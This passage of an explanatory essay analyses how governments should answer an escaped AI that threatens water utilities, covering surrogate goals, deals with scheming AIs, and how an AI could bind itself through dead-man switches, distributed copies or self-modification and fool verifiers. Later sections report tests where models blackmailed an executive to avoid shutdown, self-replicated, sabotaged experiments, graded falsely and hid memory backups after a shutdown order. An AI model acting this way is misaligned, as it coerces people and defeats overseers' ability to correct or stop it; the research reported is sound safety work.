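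Lapan and Sandler's analysis implies that a government has to make itself unable to break a pledge not to concede, for example through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding. *Children Held Hostage* (1988), a Los Angeles Times commentary on a Soviet hostage crisis, suggested that the United States consider having no declared policy. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced none, so he could concede without losing credibility, whereas the United States had badly damaged its own credibility through secret arms sales. Having no policy makes conceding less damaging, but it also gives up whatever deterrence a pledge provides.

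### Whether paying ends the matter

So far, we have assumed that the government loses 10 by conceding and that this settles the matter. If the AI keeps making demands, ten such losses add up to 100, as much as the harm the concessions were meant to prevent. A government that concedes five times and then refuses loses 150, compared with 100 if it had refused at the start. Yet each new demand presents the same choice between losing 10 and losing 100, so officials who consider only the current demand will concede every time.

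Causal reasoners can also take future demands into account. If a further demand for 10 follows each payment with probability *p*, a government that always pays will lose 10/(1 − *p*) on average. That is 20 when *p* is 50%, and it reaches 100, the harm from refusing, only when *p* is 90%. So if one refusal would end the series, paying is still better unless the AI is very likely to return each time. With a harm of 10,000, *p* would have to exceed 99.9%. These figures depend on the demands staying the same size. If each demand is double the last, the government will have paid 150 by the fourth.

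If officials concede, the AI might return with another threat. It would gain by promising not to, because officials would then be more willing to concede, but Schelling explains why such promises are hard to make. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to keep silent in return, but they may find no way to guarantee that silence. Companies can make binding promises partly because others can sue them. An escaped AI has no assets that a court could seize, and the device that makes its threat credible doesn't stop it from making another. The AI could show good faith by revealing how it broke into the utilities, but it might know other ways in.

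The best reply to the problem of repeated demands is that paying also gives the government more time. It has ten days now. If paying gives it six months to rebuild the control systems so that the AI can't attack them again, the government might pay once or twice and then refuse safely. Paying makes much less sense for a government that has no plan to remove the weakness.

Other threateners may also learn that the government pays. If one payment attracts more than nine further demands of 10 each, the total loss will be greater than the loss from the attack. Secrecy might limit the number of new demands, but the arms sales to Iran became public, and the AI could announce the payment itself.

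How much a payment encourages other threateners depends on how they choose their targets. Criminals who follow the government's record will learn from it, and a causal reasoner should count their later threats against paying. An AI that could already predict the officials' choice learns nothing by watching them make it, so refusing would not change its forecast. Against threateners like that, a causal reasoner has less reason to refuse, while a functional decision theorist has more.

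### Demands that shift power

Some concessions make the next threat worse. The AI in the water utilities case demands computing power, which it could use to run more copies of itself or search for weaknesses in other networks. Suppose each concession lets it return with a threat three times as large. It demands 10 under threat of 100, then 30 under threat of 300, then 90 under threat of 900. Each time, the government loses a tenth as much by conceding as it would by refusing. After three concessions the government has lost 130, more than it would have lost in the first attack, and the AI can threaten harm of 2,700.

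A government that foresaw this would refuse the first demand if refusing would keep the AI from growing stronger. The causal effects of refusing would be reason enough, without appealing to what the AI had predicted. Let *V* be the further loss officials expect from strengthening the threatener by conceding. They should concede only if *D* + *V* < *H*. If the computing power gives the AI a 5% chance of becoming able to do harm worth 10,000, and it would use that ability, *V* is 500. The total expected loss from conceding is then 510, and the government should refuse and accept the attack on the water utilities. If that attack would itself do harm worth 10,000, conceding is still better.

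The Soviet crisis involved a demand of this kind. The authorities gave the hostage-takers an aircraft and let them keep their weapons on board. The Los Angeles Times commentary called this an enormous risk, because the hostage-takers could have made new demands once they controlled the plane.

By contrast, a demand that a company publish a statement or apologise gives an AI little to help it make another threat. *V* is then close to zero, apart from the encouragement to others, and the case for conceding is strongest. Money falls in between, because an AI could spend it on computing power, though sellers and banks might notice. The most dangerous demands are to turn off monitoring, hand over passwords or release a copy of the AI's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Meeting them weakens the target's defences as well as strengthening the AI, and nobody can reliably take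 back a copy of the weights once it has spread.

A concession can also strengthen the government. In the model in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005), only moderate terrorists accept concessions, which leaves extremists in control and makes the organisation more militant. Governments may concede anyway, because the former terrorists help them fight those who remain. Something similar could happen with AI systems if several with different aims made a threat together and one of them accepted a deal to expose the others. It is less likely with identical copies of one system, which would probably all accept or all refuse.

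Officials could try to meet a dangerous demand in a safer form. They might offer computing power in a data centre that they could switch off if the AI made another threat. The planted software might accept this, since it checks only that the computing power has arrived. But if the AI expected the government to switch the machines off as soon as the danger had passed, it could have written the software to keep checking. The government would then have to leave the machines running until engineers had found and removed the software.

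## Policies between refusing and conceding

The officials could adopt a policy between always refusing and always conceding, such as conceding to each threat with a probability of one in six. They could also act before any threat arrives, either to reduce what a refusal would destroy or to ensure that an AI gains more by trading than by threatening.

### Conceding with a set probability

The idea of conceding at random comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts everything will receive tiny offers. But Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* points out that a responder who rejects everything below an equal share also does badly, because two people whose ideas of a fair share differ by one cent would both get nothing.

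Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers often, but not quite often enough to make them worth proposing. Suppose two players are splitting 12 sweets and the responder considers 6:6 fair. If the proposer keeps 7 and offers 5, the responder accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time. The proposer then averages slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so a fair offer would have done better. When the sum is $10, Arbital has the responder accept an offer of *x* dollars (below $5) with probability 5/(10 − *x*), raised to the power 1.01. An offer of $4 then earns the proposer $4.99 on average, and an offer of $1 earns $4.97. The penalty is deliberately small because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* notes.

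Some defenders of refusal would treat threats in the same way. Let *g* be what the threatener gains from a concession, *c* the execution cost, and *p* the chance that the target concedes. On average the threat brings the threatener

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is zero or less as long as *p* ≤ *c*/(*g* + *c*). In the water utilities case *g* is 10 and *c* is 2, so the limit is 2/12, or one in six. Officials could roll a die and pay only on a six. To make the threat a losing one for the AI, and not just pointless, they would pay slightly less often than that.

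The ultimatum game follows the same formula, except that the limit becomes (*f* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*) if the other side has a fair claim to some amount *f* without making any threat. The table compares several cases. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and one of them has made it impossible to swerve.

| Case | *f* | *g* | *c* | Highest safe chance of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
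| Ultimatum game, 7:5 offer | 6 | 7 | 0 | 86% |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 97% |
| Water utilities | 0 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Water utilities, cheaper attack | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Water utilities, free attack | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The rule looks very attractive in chicken, where the target can swerve 97% of the time without making the tactic profitable, because the driver who refuses to swerve would also be in the crash. An AI that attacks water utilities doesn't need drinking water, so the attack wouldn't harm it in the same way. As *c*, the threatener's own loss if the threat is carried out, approaches zero, so does the highest chance of conceding that keeps the threat unprofitable, and the rule becomes plain refusal. That loss may well be low for an AI with copies elsewhere and no property to lose.

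Even if it concedes one time in six, the rule does little for a government that receives an irrevocable threat. Officials still refuse five times out of six, and every refusal ends in the attack. Their average loss is 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 100 = 85, compared with 100 under plain refusal. Rolling the die beats yielding as long as *q*, the rate of unresponsive threats, is below 11.8%, only slightly higher than the 10% limit for plain refusal.

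Officials also need to know *c* to apply the rule, and the AI has a reason to exaggerate it. If officials believed that the attack would cost the AI 20, they would pay two thirds of the time. If it really cost 2, the AI would gain 6 on average from each threat. Officials who aren't sure should therefore assume a low figure, which means refusing more often.

The officials must also roll only once. An AI could write its software to ignore the first two refusals and ask again. If officials rolled again each time, the chance that they would pay at some point would be 42%, far above the safe limit. Paying still looks better after a roll that requires refusal, so the officials need to be bound to the result as firmly as they would be to a policy of refusal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) mentions cryptographic coin flips and public sources of randomness, which would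 let others check afterwards that the draw was honest. Even then, a minister would have to tell a city that it had lost its water because of a die roll.

### Making a refused threat less harmful

A government could accept that it will sometimes refuse threats, and try to change what happens when it does. The best-known way is to use surrogate goals. Suppose Bob runs a business through an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care about Alice burning $100 as much as he cares about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her the same if the agent refuses, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

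All else equal, Alice has no reason to switch to the new, harmless threat. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the target slightly readier to concede to the harmless threat than to the harmful one. For example, the target might respond to a harmless threat that would reduce Alice's payoff by 1.6 as it would to a harmful one that would reduce it by 2. Alice would then do slightly better by choosing the harmless threat. A larger difference would also compensate her for the risk that the target is only pretending to care about the harmless threat.

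If this worked in the water utilities case, refusal would lead to (0, −2) instead of (−100, −2). Combined with the die, it would reduce the government's average loss per threat from 85 to under 2.

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won. They make the same demands as before, and the only change is how much harm results if they fail to agree.

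Renegotiation is another example. DiGiovanni imagines two agents, A and B, bargaining over what values to give a successor. Each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, the programs work as follows:

1. Each program checks whether the other one can renegotiate. If not, it acts exactly as before, doomsday device included.
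2. If both can, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, and they fail to agree.
3. Each then proposes a fallback. Here both propose that each side should try to take over without using doomsday devices.
4. The proposals match, so the fallback replaces the doomsday device.

The fallback is still a fight in which one side may lose everything, but it is better for both sides than the original outcome, and neither had to lower its demand.

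The two sides might propose different fallbacks and so still fail to agree. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a solution in which each side submits a set of fallbacks it would accept. In its example, two nations are dividing territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war over it. Under certain assumptions, it is in each nation's own interest to offer fallbacks that leave neither worse off than if it had given up all the territory. With the numbers from the water utilities case, the same guarantee would give the government at least −10, its loss from conceding, and the AI at least 0.

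That would be far better than −100 for the government, but it would also remove the AI's loss from carrying out the threat. With *c* at zero, the AI would gain from making a threat if there were any chance that officials would give in. This is a general problem with making conflict less damaging, because parties who expect a mild outcome may demand more, just as people with good insurance may take more risks.

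DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. One test for this is whether an agent demands the same from counterparts that take part as from those that don't. A stricter test is whether it would have demanded the same if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, but would otherwise have demanded 50%, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled which test matters.

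The order matters too. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal first, the agent that later decides how hard to bargain will care about the threats it might provoke. If he instead fixes the agent's demands first, he can set them high, knowing nobody will be able to hurt him, and Alice would then have little reason to cooperate. The surrogate goal also works only if Alice believes the agent really cares whether she burns money.

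Under these conditions, a policy between refusing and conceding can't help once the message making an irrevocable threat has arrived. The software is already inside the utilities' networks, and a new surrogate goal can't redirect it. A fallback would work only if the AI had written one into the software from the start. Parties that lock in their demands before they can check each other's would also need to include a fallback from the start.

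### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, tested whether language models could be made to respond to surrogate threats as intended. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft the 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

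The aim was for a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without becoming readier to give in to pointless threats. The researchers estimated these rates from 20 responses per scenario. They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning (further training on examples) taught the model to answer both threats alike.
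- A three-step method had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation, with each step in a separate conversation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning came closest to the intended behaviour, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 of the scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. They also tried the three-step method on that model, but it refused to translate so often that they got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

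A surrogate goal shouldn't make a model more averse to burning money in general, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and by more than 10% when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The three-step method has an advantage here because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question.

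These results show that a developer can give a model roughly the right responses, but not that threats would move to the surrogate, because no threatener took part and the models only chose between giving in and refusing. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were well out of date by 2026, so the gaps between methods may differ for newer ones. In early trials some models never gave in to any threat. A model that refuses everything already treats both kinds of threat alike, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour.

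### What a human institution could use

The three-step method uses separate conversations partly because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. Officials would have the same difficulty, since they would remember the earlier steps. One office could rewrite each threat and pass it to another that didn't know which version was real, but officials who read the news would probably guess.

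A government can't rewrite its goals, though it might not need to. On DiGiovanni's account, what matters is how the target responds to threats, so a policy of conceding at the right rate would be enough. But that policy would commit the government to handing over valuable computing power to stop an AI from, say, deleting its own files, which nobody else needs. Voters would object, and an AI that foresaw this would go back to threatening the water supply.

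Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that proving a change of goals seems out of reach when the decisions happen in people's minds. They look instead for promises that others can check by watching what the parties do, and that courts or concern for reputation could enforce. In their main example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim it through diplomacy or by sending its navy, and if both send navies, each loses 10. The countries agree to write their choices on slips of paper, then take the actions that a table drawn up beforehand assigns to those choices. The table preserves the structure of the dispute but improves its outcomes. For instance, a country that would have got nothing because only the other sent its navy now gets 2, and each side loses about half as much in a clash. No outcome is worse for either country, so both can sign without agreeing on who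 would have won.

Two countries might manage this, but an escaped AI answers to no court and may have no reputation to protect. It would also have to sign any agreement before planting its software.

A follow-up paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), also lets the parties make payments. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, payments made safe improvements available much more often. But payments between the two parties can't help in the water utilities game. A successful threat there moves 10 units from the government to the AI and destroys nothing, so neither the peaceful outcome nor the concession can become better for one side without becoming worse for the other. By the paper's theorem, the remaining outcome therefore can't be improved without changing the game.

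The scheme to bring in an outside investor would work in theory. The government and the AI would agree that, if the AI made a threat and officials refused, the attack would not happen. Instead, the government would pay the investor 100 and the AI would pay the investor 2. Both sides would have the same reasons to threaten, refuse or concede as before, but the water would stay on. The two sides would sell the right to these payments in advance and split the proceeds. An investor who saw a 5% chance of a refused threat might pay up to 5.1 for it. The scheme requires that neither side has made other commitments before the sale, and an AI that has already planted its software does not meet that condition.

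A much simpler policy is for the government to make the attack less damaging. Unlike a surrogate goal, this doesn't depend on the AI's agreement or beliefs. If the utilities kept manual controls and spare equipment, the harm from refusing might fall from 100 to 20. Refusal would then be the better policy for any *q* below 50%, assuming that an AI always threatens a government known to yield. If the harm fell below 10, officials should refuse even after the message arrived. The AI might respond by threatening something else, so this policy works best if the government protects the things whose loss would do the most harm.

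### Trade offered before any threat

An AI that can get computing power by asking for it has less reason to threaten a water supply. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law currently gives advanced AI systems no such option. The companies that build these systems own them, and a company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. Each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be turned off.

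In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They don't think a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be credible, because if one side broke it there would be nobody left to sue. They hope instead that many small trades, such as computing power for a cure for a disease, will keep the peace. Each trade benefits both sides a little, and the prospect of many more makes peace worth more to each side than winning a conflict.

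Owning property would also give an AI something to lose. If an attack on the utilities would cost the AI 30 in confiscated assets and lost business, it would make the threat only if it thought the chance of payment was above 75%. When the attack costs it 2, the threshold is 17%. This deterrent works only if investigators can tell which AI was responsible and seize what it owns.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes a narrower proposal, for AIs that secretly work against their developers but have little chance (roughly 1% or less) of gaining lasting control of the future. A developer would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation set up to serve its interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report any security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the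 AI had kept its word. An early AI might accept because newer models, which may not share its goals, will soon replace it.

The AI would have to trust people who control nearly everything it sees and could erase its memory of the negotiation. The more power it has, the more this trust matters. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a sincere offer of half of all future resources. If humans have a 50% chance of following through, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't verify the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of future resources to it. That might dissuade an AI with a 10% chance of taking over from trying, but not one with a 20% chance.

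Little evidence so far shows whether payment changes what models do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Redwood Research and Anthropic in which Claude 3 Opus could object to a task instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering to pass its objections on to Anthropic's head of model welfare worked just as well without payment.

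Most of these deals are trades by the test that separates trades from threats. A developer that buys information about a security hole is better off than if it had never met the seller, whereas a government that pays to stop an attack is worse off, by the amount it paid, than before the AI planted the software.

The difference is less clear when the AI is selling restraint. Redwood Research's list of what an AI might offer includes not trying to take over the lab, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that we could often pay cautious AIs "not to rebel against us". Such a payment buys real restraint if the AI would otherwise have rebelled for its own reasons, but it is a concession if the AI became rebellious because rebels get paid, even without an explicit demand.

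A developer could encourage this without meaning to. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers promising each AI enough that it won't regret having helped. An AI willing to destroy humanity to make paperclips would then get far more than one that wanted staples but had scruples about hurting people. In the worst case, AIs might make their own preferences more aggressive to get more. Similarly, Transformer suggests that a model offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might learn to scheme and save the proof.

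A government could limit this by publishing its rewards in advance and basing them on what the information is worth to the utilities, not on how much damage the seller could do. An AI that reported a weakness in the utilities' control systems would then get the same reward whether or not it would ever have attacked them. It should get nothing for weaknesses it had created. This scheme is compatible with a strict refusal policy as long as the government doesn't raise the reward for an AI that makes a threat. Handing over computing power to stop an attack is a concession, even if officials would gladly have traded the same computing power for a list of security holes before the threat.

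## Whether the commitment is real: dead-man switches, distributed copies and self-modification

All four answers depend on whether a refusal would set off the attack, and so far the officials have only the AI's word that it would. The AI claims that the software is inside the utilities' networks, that it can destroy their control systems, and that the AI can no longer stop it. If the software is missing or doesn't work, refusing does no harm. If it works but the AI can still stop it, the officials face an ordinary threat, which the AI would lose 2 by carrying out.

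An AI could give up its ability to back down by leaving the attack to a simple mechanism, by spreading it among copies of itself, or by changing its own motives. Each method gives the target different ways to stop the attack and different evidence to ask for.

### Dead-man switches

A dead-man switch is a mechanism that acts unless someone keeps stopping it. The software in the water utilities is one, since it will attack unless it detects that the computing power has arrived. The AI can't reconsider after a refusal, and the software will run even if officials have shut the AI down.

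*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how AI systems might bind themselves, argues that simple mechanisms are well suited to destructive threats. Such mechanisms can't express a complicated trade agreement, but outsiders can understand them more easily than they can understand an AI's mind. The survey also warns that the AI that built the mechanism still exists and may have arranged a way to back out.

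Engineers could stop the software by finding and removing it, or by disconnecting the control systems it is meant to attack. The software can detect the government's payment only through whatever signal it checks, so engineers who identified that signal could also fake it. They would need to be careful, because the software might treat a sudden loss of contact as a refusal.

For the same reason, a dead-man switch can go off by mistake. A network fault might prevent the software from detecting the concession, and the government would then lose both the computing power and the water supply. If the chance of this were one in five, the expected loss from conceding would rise from 10 to 30. That is still much less than 100, but it weakens the case for conceding when officials already doubt that the device is real.

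Officials could ask the AI to reveal the location of one installation, or to send a sample of the software for testing. Either would be useful evidence but would also help engineers find and disable the rest. That gives an AI with a real device a good reason to refuse, which a bluffing AI can also cite.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The closest historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test in November 1984 in which one missile flew across the country, broadcasting a launch order that a second missile obeyed. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. In a crisis, he wrote, the general staff would send a radio station part of the launch codes. If the station then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions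 nearby, it would send the order to fire. A small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures, and everything else was automatic.

Other accounts give people a larger role. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that an operator in a bunker would make the final decision, with little information beyond the system's own readings. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes Perimeter as one of several channels for sending a launch order. He says outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but he concludes from their documents that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way.

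*Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) quotes one of these documents, from 1985. In it Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry, complained that the leadership had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike. He would hardly have complained about this if the system that flew in November 1984 already provided it. Podvig's account therefore seems more likely to be right, although he calls the surviving record fragmentary. Blair also mentions a team, so the two disagree mainly about whether the team could have decided not to launch.

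Perimeter was also easy to call off. Soviet leaders would have switched it on only in a crisis. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that it would shut itself down if it could still reach the defence ministry. The Soviet government kept several ways to stop the device even though it feared losing its whole leadership in a surprise attack.

It had good reason to, because the sensors could have been misled. Barrett's examples of possible causes include terrorist bombs, network failures and meteorites. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least a thousand tons of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. A meteorite alone would not have set off Perimeter, because the system also required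 a loss of communications.

A secret device can't deter anyone. Belyakov's proposal included "a notification to the adversary", but the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. Thompson suggested that Soviet secrecy was so strict that even the country's own arms negotiators didn't know about Perimeter, and that the Americans might have used the information to disable or trick the system. He also thought Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If they were sure that someone could retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a radar warning was real.

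An AI making a threat can't keep its device secret in this way, because it has to tell the target enough to be believed. Every detail that makes the device more believable also makes it easier to find.

### Distributed copies

Suppose that instead of planting software, the AI has placed fifty copies of itself on computers around the world. Each copy can attack the utilities and has instructions to do so if the government refuses. Officials can't prevent the attack by shutting down the system that made the threat. That system can't be sure of stopping the attack either, because it would have to reach every copy.

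After a refusal, however, each copy can still choose between attacking and losing 2, or dropping the matter and losing nothing, just as the original could. If the original would give up in that position, the copies should too. Copying an AI makes its threat harder to stop by force, but the threat becomes irrevocable only if something else commits the copies to carrying it out.

If the copies decided independently, an attack could be likely even if each copy was unlikely to attack. If each of the fifty had a 5% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one would attack would be 92%. But identical copies with the same information would probably all decide alike, which would keep the chance close to 5%. For copies that had been running for months in different places, the chance would be somewhere in between.

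Calling the copies back is difficult for a similar reason. If an order to stand down has a 99% chance of reaching each copy, there is about a 40% chance that at least one won't receive it. Copies that do receive it might not believe it, because officials have a reason to forge such an order. So a government that meets the demand might still be attacked by a copy that has lost contact with the others, or receive a new demand from one that doesn't consider itself bound by the deal.

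Officials could test whether the copies exist by asking for simultaneous replies from several places, or by checking whether the AI still answers after they have shut down its known servers. Neither test is conclusive, because one system can send messages through many machines. Even if the copies exist, they might not be willing to attack.

Current models can make working copies of themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a vulnerable server and replicated there 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 33% of the time. Up to a year earlier, the rates were 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5.

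Removing an AI that had spread widely would be very hard. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, examined three drastic measures that a country might take alone and at short notice. The country could set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, shut down the global internet, or send specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The study found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The measures could themselves cause catastrophic damage and might provoke nuclear retaliation. A complete internet shutdown is also nearly impossible because the internet is decentralised.

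Officials can protect a water supply by keeping the AI's copies out of the utilities' control systems, even if they can't destroy every copy. A copy on another continent can't do much to pumps that operators are running by hand. A widespread AI being hard to remove matters more if it can threaten many different things, because officials would then have to defend all of them for as long as any copies survived.

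### Self-modification

An AI could also edit its code or retrain itself so that it will attack after a refusal, however much that harms it. Unlike simple planted software, the modified system could still adapt its attack to the target's defences. It would lose only the ability to decide that attacking was no longer worthwhile.

The change might not last, because a system that can modify itself once may be able to undo the modification, unless it has also removed that ability. It might also leave an unmodified copy somewhere, or build a successor that reconsiders the commitment. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could hand decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a fixed way, but this has the same weakness if the successor can modify itself too.

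Training also might not produce the intended behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in test scenarios. They trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up opportunities for misconduct very similar to those in the tests, but the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also gave good ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

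An AI that trained itself to carry out threats might have similar trouble. It could carry them out in rehearsals but not in the real case, or become so ready to attack that it punished a target that had complied. But it would need to learn only one behaviour in one kind of situation, and direct training works best for that.

The AI might offer its code as proof that it has changed. Suppose it sends officials a program that always attacks after a refusal. The officials then know that such a program exists, but they still need to know that the machines with access to the utilities are running it, that they will still be running it in ten days, and that no other program can overrule it. The AI could have written this version to show to officials while it kept running the original. Testing the program wouldn't expose the trick, because the officials' copy would behave the same way whichever version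 the AI was running.

Some computer chips can issue a signed record of which program they have loaded. This would help officials check whether the commitment is real, but a record from one machine doesn't cover the AI's other machines. Officials could check more thoroughly if they controlled the hardware, but then they could also switch it off.

Even someone who has the right code may not be able to tell from it what an AI intends. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers on AI safety often imagined AI systems with elegant designs, which could verify each other's intentions by reading each other's source code. Modern systems are large neural networks that no one fully understands. The survey compares them to animal brains and points out that researchers still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, even though they have mapped its connections.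 It adds that an AI might make itself easy to inspect after secretly changing something in its surroundings.

Readers of the survey were more hopeful. One suggested that two AIs could run copies of each other in imaginary situations and watch what the copies did, without understanding how they worked. Another thought that checking a neural network might be easier than hiding intentions in it, and that an AI could publicly commit to using a particular network. These ideas might work between equally capable AIs, but human officials would have more trouble, because a copy that recognised an imaginary situation as a test might not behave as the AI would in a real one.

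The survey also predicts that threats will be harder to verify than offers of cooperation. Both sides of a trade benefit from checking that the other is sincere, but the target of a threat has little reason to help the threatener prove its sincerity. The survey gives the example of a kidnapper, who can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostage.

### What current models have done

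Tests have shown that models will make threats, but not that they will bind themselves to carry them out. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic set up its June 2025 stress test of 16 models. Each model worked as an email agent in a fictional company and learned from the company's messages that an executive, Kyle, was about to shut it down and replace it. In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. Other messages revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

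Five leading models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%. In control runs, where the models weren't going to be replaced, none blackmailed anyone. So the prospect of replacement seems to have prompted the blackmail.

These rates come from tests in which researchers deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm (Fortune, 2025), so they don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary work. But Salib notes that models blackmailed less often when they suspected a test, so they might do it more often if they believed the same situation was real.

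In the one blackmail message that Salib quotes, Claude mentioned no binding device. It told Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive details of the affair if he went ahead with the shutdown, and that the information would stay confidential if he cancelled it. It did not explain how the details would get out once it was shut down. Claude would have had to send them beforehand or arrange for something else to send them afterwards. If it had done neither, Kyle could have ended the threat by shutting it down at once.

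Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail mainly on safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a model worked as an agent, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests.

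Newer models score much better on the original tests, partly because they recognise them as tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that it knew it was being tested.

Their main subject is a new set of simulated workplaces, in which they deliberately searched for serious failures. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per model, and had another model classify the results. They describe four kinds of failure:

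- **Sabotage.** Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. Ten of the other models never did so secretly in 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once.
- **Helping with fraud.** DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide a founder's suspicious payment in all 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.
- **False grading.** Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong grades in 85.6% of 90 trials when a correct grade would have trained other models out of behaviour it approved of. This fell to 16.7% when a wrong grade would have had that effect.
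- **Leaking through people.** Claude Opus 4.5 helped an employee make a safety concern public after the company had told the model to drop the matter. Models rarely leaked secrets directly. The highest rate was 3 runs in 20, by Claude Opus 4.7.

None of these is a threat by the model, so none tests whether it would bind itself to carry one out. Gemini's sabotage comes closest to using a binding device. In one run, Gemini planted a file that stopped a scheduled training run from having its intended effect hours later, with no further action by the model. But it kept the file secret and asked for nothing.

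In another simulation, Gemini received an order to shut down and published a backup of its memory files first. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it made a second, hidden one. The backups contained notes, not the model itself, and Gemini didn't use them to threaten anyone. The scenario was based on a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Lynch and colleagues say the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind, but it published the attack without threatening to do so first.

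### Bluffing
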